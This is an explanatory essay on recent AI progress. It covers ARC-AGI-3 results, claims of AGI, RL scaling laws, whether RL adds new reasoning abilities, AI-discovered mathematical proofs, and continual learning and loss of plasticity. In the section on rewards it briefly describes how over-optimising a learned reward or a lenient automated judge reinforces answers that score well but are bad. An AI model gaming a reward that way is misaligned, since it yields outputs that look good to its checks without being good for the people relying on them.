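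Good results on older benchmarks don't guarantee good results on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its harness may explain some of that gap, since Astra at low reasoning effort scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98% with the adapter.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) provides evidence from an agent with better-documented methods. The agent uses an open-source language model, compressed to run on a single graphics processor without internet access. It tests ideas about a game with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest, without training any weights on the test games. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, according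 to Faisal.

Frieder's result makes it less likely that this kind of learning requires a secret method. But the system's designer built the procedure for testing and recording hypotheses specifically for this benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence that a model can organise the search itself than Astra's standard score is. Frieder attributes the performance to many complementary choices in design, inference and training. One of the two entries selected for each contest used weights trained with RL.

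### Whether general intelligence has arrived

After Astra's release in September, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which quotes both, notes that neither gave a definition or a test.

ARC Prize doesn't regard its own benchmark as such a test. It called Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, said there wasn't yet enough evidence to call Astra generally intelligent.

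The AGI Society compared Astra's record with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society found that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities.

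It also warned against crediting one system with the achievements of several. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's methods can produce, but it doesn't show that Astra alone has every ability involved.

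Astra also did much less well on some practical work. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. According to TNW, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on a broad index of abilities, the same score as the model it replaced. The very large gain on ARC-AGI-3 didn't bring a similar gain everywhere, so the games are much better evidence of fast learning than of broad ability.

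The next benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not only the application of known ones. In April, the technical report had said that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". By December, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

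## What does scaling up training add?

AI companies disclose too little about their training for ARC-AGI-3 scores to show what made the models improve. Researchers who publish their methods can study the narrower question of what a model gains from more of the same training. They broadly agree that more RL improves a model until the gains eventually level off, but they disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

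### From power laws to ceilings

Scaling laws began with pretraining. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's prediction error follows a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. For example, if the exponent for compute is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by 11%. Developers could therefore test ideas on small models and predict how a large one would do. But they can't tell from a lower error which abilities a model has gained.

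To find a comparable law for RL, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems with checkable answers, going through the same problems repeatedly and usually making 16 attempts at each. Every 100 steps, they measured the average pass rate on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. The results fit a curve that levels off:

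$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $R_0$ is 0.21, $A$ is 0.61, $B$ is 2 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 2,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate will reach 0.41 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.53 after 4,000, 0.59 after 8,000 and 0.60 after 16,000.

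For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed it closely. Such forecasts help with planning, but predicting one more doubling is a fairly easy test once a curve has begun to flatten.

Some design choices raise the ceiling, while others mainly let training approach it sooner.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
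|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Beats the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the compute |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | 0.61 instead of 0.52 | Not the main effect |
| CISPO update rule instead of DAPO | Much higher | Somewhat faster |
| Writing answers and training at the same time | About the same | Much faster |
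| Other ways of normalising rewards | About the same | Little change |

The update rule matters because the answers come from a slightly older copy of the model, and training has to correct for the difference. DAPO can drop a token from the update once its probability has changed too much, while CISPO keeps the token but caps its weight. Numerical precision also matters because the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them round numbers differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

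Changing the rounding moves the ceiling by nine points, so the ceiling belongs to a particular recipe and can't be a limit on RL in general. The effects of these choices also depend on each other. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they reached it. The curve also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so it can't show what a steady supply of new, harder problems would do.

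Work in 2026 suggests that such predictions are less dependable outside the original setting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived two approximations to parts of the same process, a curve that levels off and a straight line on which each doubling of compute brings the same gain. They found that forecast accuracy varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. Khatri and colleagues had left the search for a law covering both pretraining and RL to future work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses chess to study how much pretraining RL needs. Its models learn from human play, then improve through RL, and a computer can check every move.

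### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A rising average pass rate doesn't show whether a model has learned a new method or is using an old one more often. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k with a large k therefore detects abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

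Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before RL) solves one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models. The trained models did better when both had few attempts at a problem, but the base models did better when both had many. This held across several model families, sizes and RL algorithms. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that RL had narrowed the range of problems the trained models could solve.

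*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this to RL having nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails, as with the earlier one-in-a-million question. Even on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, all 16 of 16 attempts fail 85% of the time. Ordinary RL therefore learns least from the problems where a new idea is most needed.

However, pass@k can make a base model look more capable than it is. Answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. A fair comparison requires checking the reasoning as well as the answer.

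The claim that an ability was "already present" also needs a limit on the number of attempts. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would write any proof, and by that standard RL could never add an ability. If the question is whether these methods suffice in practice, raising a success rate from one in a billion to one in a hundred is equivalent to creating an ability.

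### Evidence that longer or harder training helps

The best-known counterexample to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, this longer training produced solution strategies that the base model lacked, and the model performed about as well as larger ones on some benchmarks. ProRL uses a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference policy. These resets let the model keep moving away from where it started, as in the earlier calculation, where three rounds raised the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 77%.

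*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), meaning rewards that a computer can check. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The total number of solvable problems can therefore stay the same even while the model learns to solve new ones. When the researchers trained only on problems from the hardest group, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

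This is good evidence that RL can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, but weaker evidence that the base model had no chance at all. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of RL depends on the task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 maths problems. Usually, single-attempt accuracy rose while pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a task the base Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, pass@1024 changed in opposite directions depending on whether Qwen had trained only on maths or also on 5,000 coding problems.

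The team also compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after RL, sampling 16 answers to each of 240 questions at both stages. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, whereas 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is usually much faster. But 16 answers are a small sample, and a method the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples.

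Cheng and colleagues propose that RL mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. Suppose a model uses algebra 60% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and a diagram 10%. If algebra and diagrams both worked on every similar training problem, but search often failed, the trained model uses algebra 86% of the time and diagrams 14%. It gets better at problems that need a diagram but can no longer solve those that need a search. Changing these preferences can also widen coverage without adding a strategy. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, pass@1024 rises from 10% to 64%.

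This explains most of the conflicting results, but the theory assumes a fixed list of strategies. It therefore shows that wider coverage doesn't require new strategies, but leaves open whether RL ever produces any.

Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes a model's final output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a meaning. Thirteen features had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and the paper interprets these as reasoning behaviour that RL built from scratch. The two findings are compatible, because a model could learn new habits of reasoning while still representing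 arithmetic errors in the same way.

Developers can change the usual method if it neglects hard problems. *CoScale-RL* (2026) collects more worked solutions to each problem the model can't solve and trains the model to imitate them. Once the model occasionally solves the problem, training switches to RL with more attempts. This gets round the lack of reward, but the new idea may then come from the worked solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating three jobs separately: preserving rare but useful methods, sharpening reliable ones and discovering new ones. It argues that ordinary RL only sharpens reliable methods. Most of the advantage of its own method came from keeping the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

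### What current systems reach in mathematics

These experiments used fairly small models. The strongest evidence of what large ones can do comes from problems nobody had solved, because a model can't have copied the answers from its training data. One of these was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999.

The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables can all hold at once, when each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination of $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that no algorithm could do fundamentally better: for some fixed $c > 0$, every algorithm would need at least $2^{cn}$ steps. In October, an OpenAI model found an algorithm that takes roughly

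$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. As $n$ grows, this exponent becomes smaller than $cn$ for any fixed $c$, so the hypothesis is false. A computer has checked a proof with a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent refutation.

The result matters for theory because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. It has no practical use yet. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The theorist Lance Fortnow adds in a Computational Complexity blog post, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the result gives nothing new for problems such as finding the shortest tour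 of a set of cities. The larger question of P versus NP, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, remains open. In December, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

Three weeks before the refutation, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists among them a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute on average. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math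 problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

A success rate of about 9% is valuable here because a failed proof wastes only compute, provided someone or something can recognise the successes. The same applies to much larger searches. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations came from 10,000 agents, and The Next Web adds that they worked for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of agent time.

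These results show that current systems can go well beyond what people have written down. They don't settle the pass@k dispute, because nobody outside the companies knows how the same models would have done before RL. In its statement on how it obtained its proof, Anthropic says that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, but it doesn't describe the model's size, training data or RL. OpenAI also used unreleased models, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports objections to this secrecy.

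DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has disclosed more about an older model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues note that RL for this model took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also note that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. RL therefore probably contributed a good deal to the latest results, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

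### Tasks that nobody can check easily

Fortnow illustrates P versus NP with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of that size, but checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 comparisons, one for each pair. Mathematical proofs can likewise be very hard to find but easy for a program such as Lean to check.

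Much valuable work has no such test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results. In their own project, agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

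The rejections show a gap, but one round of reviews can't show that it is growing. The paper about them also dates from July, before OpenAI and Anthropic announced the autumn's proofs. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

The same gap appears within mathematics. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and says it has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The website that hosts Anthropic's refutation labels it as mostly AI-generated text, parts of which people understand. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it explains anything or that the theorem was worth proving. People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, as Szeider did for OpenAI's.

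RL in particular is limited by rewards that are hard to specify. In pretraining, the target is the next word of the text, so nobody has to judge the model's predictions, but RL needs a score for every attempt. Cheng and colleagues' training run involved about 1.6 million answers, which would take an expert about 800 working years to grade at an hour each.

An automated judge is cheaper, but it makes mistakes, and its mistakes do the most harm when success is rare. Suppose a judge accepts every good answer and 1% of bad ones. If the model is right half the time, 99% of the rewarded answers are good. If it is right once in 1,000 attempts, only 9% are, so training mainly reinforces bad answers that the judge accepts. An imperfect reward can therefore improve an ability the model already has, yet be almost useless for discovering a new one. With an exact proof checker, every rewarded answer is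 right, however rare success is.

Training with learned rewards has nevertheless produced large gains. Researchers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict their choices, and use its predictions as the reward. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as RL optimized a learned reward further, the predicted reward kept rising, but the quality it was supposed to measure rose at first and then fell.

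A rubric splits the judgement into smaller, more specific questions. For a medical answer, the questions might be whether it names the likely cause, warns about a dangerous drug interaction and tells the patient when to seek help. A language model answers each question, and the reward is a weighted total. In 2025 Gunjal and colleagues reported that models trained with rubrics like this did better on medical questions than models trained with a single overall score from a judge. Rubrics are most useful when experts can list in advance what a good answer contains. A rubric for a research paper could include whether the experiment has a control group, but it may take years to learn whether the idea was worth pursuing.

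## Can the recipe support lifelong learning?

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it, so the model can't learn from feedback that takes years to arrive. Sutton thinks a general agent has to keep changing its weights for as long as it runs. Others think a frozen model can manage with a long context, stored notes and occasional retraining.

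### Two ways that further training goes wrong

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when new training overwrites what a network had already learned. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) calls it a persistent challenge and lists the usual remedies. Developers can mix old examples into the new training (replay), penalise changes to the network (regularisation), or train the network to reproduce its own earlier outputs (distillation).

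Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, *Nature*, 2024) tested for it with a long series of easy tasks. In each task, the network had to tell apart photographs of a different pair of things, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 photographs, going through the set 250 times, and was then tested on 200 new ones. Later pairs were no harder on average, so falling scores would mean that the network was losing its ability to learn.

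On early tasks the network got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some settings it did worse. In another test, the network learned 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time while still training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but after 40 kinds it fell behind, and by the end it was 5% less accurate.

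The same problem occurred in RL. The researchers used PPO, a standard RL algorithm, to train a simulated ant to walk, and they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then fell sharply, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. An RL agent changes its own data whenever it changes its behaviour, so it can face new learning problems even when its environment stays the same.

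### Replacing the least useful units

In the failing networks, many units had become almost inactive and others duplicated each other. A new network starts with random weights, which give its units varied roles, but ordinary training gradually uses up that variety. Continual backpropagation restores some of it. Each step includes an ordinary training update, after which the algorithm estimates how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

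$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k| .$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. A unit has a low score $u$ if it is rarely active or its outgoing weights are small. From time to time, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. It also protects new units from replacement for a while, since they would otherwise have the lowest scores. In the image test, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

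Continual backpropagation prevented the loss of plasticity in the image tests, and almost entirely prevented it in the ant when combined with a small penalty on large weights. The penalty alone also helped in many cases, while some popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser, worsened the loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough for sustained learning and needs a continuing source of randomness. But they designed these tests to measure plasticity, and the results don't show that continual backpropagation prevents forgetting. The network kept training on old images in one image test, and they didn't test it on old pairs in the other.

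### Larger language models

The networks in the *Nature* study were small by current standards. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

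Training on other languages helped at first, and then every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The decline started later in larger models, roughly according to

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Making a model ten times larger delays the decline by a factor of about 6.7. For a model with a billion parameters, the unrounded formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This is close to an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining.

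Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale can delay the problem but not prevent it. Extended to a trillion parameters, though, their formula gives a delay of about 540 trillion tokens, which might be enough for many purposes. This estimate is very uncertain, because such a model would be over 3,000 times larger than any they tested. They also describe the effect as relatively small, and it is far milder than the ant's collapse.

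Smaller models lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed together throughout training, so sudden changes of task can't be the only cause. Inactive units can't fully explain the loss either. In one layer of a 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of units were nearly inactive, but in a 12-million-parameter model the share of such units stopped rising while learning continued to deteriorate. The loss occurred even though all the models had a penalty on large weights. The team suggests continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but didn't test it.

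Short sequences of tasks do much less damage. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), language models were trained on maths, then programming, then general questions, and later tasks were only mildly harder for them to learn. Cho and colleagues have tried to prevent both forgetting and loss of plasticity in models with over a billion parameters, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that eight tasks may be too few to reveal a loss of plasticity.

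### Why exact Bayesian learning doesn't forget

In theory, Bayes' rule already solves the problem. If $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters and $D_t$ for the data from task $t$, then

$$p(\theta \,|\, D_1,\dots,D_t) \;\propto\; p(D_t\,|\,\theta)\; p(\theta \,|\, D_1,\dots,D_{t-1}),$$

provided the tasks' data are independent once $\theta$ is known. Yesterday's posterior is today's prior. The agent can discard the old data, because the posterior retains everything they showed about $\theta$, and learning the tasks one at a time gives the same answer as learning them together.

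Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution after each task, so any information the simpler distribution omits is unavailable when the model learns the next task. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. The first task depends only on their sum, which should be 2, and the second depends only on $a$, which should be 3. Setting $a = 3$ and $b = -1$ solves both. The table compares exact updating with an approximation that treats the weights as independent. Both start from a prior centred on zero with standard deviation 1, and the target for each task is measured with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

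| | After first task | After second task | Sum after second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | $a = 1.00$, $b = 1.00$ | $a = 2.96$, $b = -0.95$ | 2.01 |
| Independent weights | $a = 1.00$, $b = 1.00$ | $a = 1.99$, $b = 1.00$ | 2.99 |

Under the exact posterior after the first task, each weight is very uncertain, but if one rises, the other must fall. The approximation can't represent that link, so when $a$ rises, $b$ stays where it is and the model forgets the sum. The approximation also underestimates the uncertainty in each weight, with a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.71, so it moves $a$ only halfway to its new target, a kind of lost plasticity. Keeping every link would prevent both errors here, but a model with a billion weights has about $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs of weights.

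In 2018 Cuong Nguyen and colleagues applied variational updating to neural networks and found that keeping a small set of old examples helped. This is a sensible fix, but it gives up part of the advantage of not needing old data. AXIOM instead reduces interference between old and new knowledge by growing its mixture models, but its tests were too short to show much about lifelong learning.

Even exact updating can fail if the model assumes the world never changes. An agent that averages 10,000 measurements of a floor's friction will barely adjust its estimate after somebody polishes the floor. It needs a model in which friction can change, and the designer has to build that possibility in or find a way for the agent to learn it.

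### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think an agent can never finish learning because it is too small to model the world fully. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their big world hypothesis, from 2024, that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton argues this is obvious because the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that two equally complex minds can't fully model each other. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and should keep adjusting them to suit the part of the world it is in.

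Suppose an agent can store only one number, its forecast of tomorrow's temperature. It spends 100 days in a city where the temperature is always 5°C, then 100 days in one where it is always 25°C, and keeps alternating between them. The best fixed forecast is 15°C, which gives a squared error of 100 every day. An agent that moves its forecast halfway towards each day's temperature has an average squared error of about 5. This agent does better because it keeps learning, even though the temperature in each city never changes.

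However, the rule "forecast yesterday's temperature" does slightly better, with an average of 4, even though the rule never changes. The example shows that something in a small agent must keep changing, but it can be the agent's memory instead of its weights. A language model that reads its recent notes works on the same principle.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the idea. Their agent is a program running inside its environment, as a pattern of cells can run a program in Conway's Game of Life, so it is always smaller than its world. They score it by "interactivity", which is high when its behaviour keeps becoming more complex yet remains predictable from its past. By this measure, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. In practice, they measure how much lower an agent's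 prediction errors are when it keeps learning than when it stops, so an agent that stops gets no credit by construction. The result doesn't show that such an agent would do badly at an ordinary goal. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear ones did better as they grew.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with Huh and colleagues' platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different networks are converging on a shared model of reality. If that is right, an agent with broad enough training might transfer to the real world without further learning. Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, gave self-driving cars as an example, since companies train many of them largely in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator's errors. He would rather the agent learn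 its own simulator and correct it from experience.

### The Oak architecture

Sutton proposes a design called Oak. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of his NeurIPS talk, describes it as model-based RL in which every component learns continually. Oak also gives each weight its own step size, which determines how far the weight moves in response to an error. The agent learns these step sizes by checking whether earlier adjustments helped with later data. If recent errors keep pushing a weight in the same direction, larger steps would have helped, whereas smaller steps would have helped if the errors push it back and forth.

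Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" in this way. Most weights would end up with tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only a few of them. He would combine this with continual backpropagation, which supplies new units. The cure is plausible, but with small steps the model would also be slow to correct a weight that was right for years and has become wrong. Javed adds that developers couldn't simply apply these methods to an existing language model, because the model would have to learn its step sizes from the start of training.

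Oak also creates its own abstractions, in five steps. Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building:

1. It constructs a feature, such as "the lift door is open".
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature true.
3. It learns a solution, called an option, which is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop. Here the robot goes to the lift, presses the button and stops when the door opens.
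4. It learns a model of the option's results, for example that it takes about 40 seconds and ends beside the lift.
5. It plans with that model, comparing the lift with the stairs.

If the robot sends ten motor commands a second, the option replaces 400 steps in a plan. The agent can then use the results to construct new features, and the process continues. LeCun's stacked world models have a similar purpose, but in Oak the subproblems come from features the agent has constructed itself.

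Sutton said in the podcast that there were "no instances" in AI of learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. Several agents described earlier, including PETS, do this. Javed's narrower claim, that no agent does so with abstractions it has discovered itself, is easier to defend.

Oak supports the view that RL can suffice, since its only goal is reward and its world model comes from experience. But it departs from the usual practice of training a model once and freezing it. Its learning algorithm also needs random new units and learned step sizes, in addition to reward and gradient descent. Oak therefore supports the claim that maximising reward is the right objective more than the claim that training any large network on reward is enough.

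In 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports. The company is in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, which quotes Sutton calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient". The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that they aim to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. They want it to have a trillion parameters, which Javed concedes is impossible with current memory chips. In the podcast they described combining step-size learning and continual backpropagation as work for the next couple of years. The *Nature* results support continual backpropagation in small networks but don't test the whole architecture.

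### Notes, long contexts and retraining

A frozen model can't overwrite its weights or lose its ability to learn. It can still adapt by reading, as GPT-6 Astra and Frieder's agent did in ARC-AGI-3. Astra did much better there when its harness kept a fuller record. These results are strong evidence against the idea that an agent must change its weights to learn something new.

But the games were short. An agent that reads and writes 1,000 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would fill a context of a million tokens in about two days. After that it has to summarise its context or search its files, and it may discard something before it learns why it mattered. Some skills are also hard to write down. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can't walk, then spend two or three years learning to walk again by watching their feet. A written instruction to watch their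 feet wouldn't be enough. A network with memory that had trained on many floors could adapt to a slippery one without changing its weights, but it might not adapt to losing a sense that all its training relied on.

Retraining can put such changes into the weights. Javed cites the coding tool Cursor, which collects data from many users and then updates its model in one large batch. Training on a large batch damages old knowledge less than training on a single example. Javed accepts this as continual learning but objects that it produces one model for everybody, whereas a user may want to teach their own copy something specific. Huang suggests that shared skills could go in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed agrees that context is useful but says an agent still needs to be able to change its weights.

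The other common method is to train a new model from scratch on the old and new data, which Dohare and colleagues say can cost millions of dollars each time. Suppose a developer starts with 10 trillion tokens, and each month gains 0.1 trillion more and retrains. Over a year, the developer would process about 128 trillion tokens to add 1.2 trillion new ones. A company might afford this for one shared model, perhaps by retraining less often, but not for millions of personal models.

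A long trial on a real job could decide between the two sides. Researchers could give copies of one pretrained model the same year of work, such as maintaining software whose requirements keep changing. One copy would have frozen weights and unlimited notes, another would also be retrained periodically, and a third would update its weights after each task. All would use the same total computation, including retraining. Because Javed expects his methods to work only if they are used from the start of training, a fourth model would need to use them throughout, with its pretraining matched to the others'.

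The researchers would regularly test old skills and measure how quickly each model learned new ones, including some that are hard to put into words. If the frozen model kept up even after its experience reached a hundred times the length of its context, Sutton would be wrong that weights have to keep changing, at least for that kind of work. If it fell further behind each month while a continually learning model kept improving, notes would not be an adequate substitute for changing the weights. If periodic retraining closed the gap within the same budget, an agent would need to change its weights, but not continuously.
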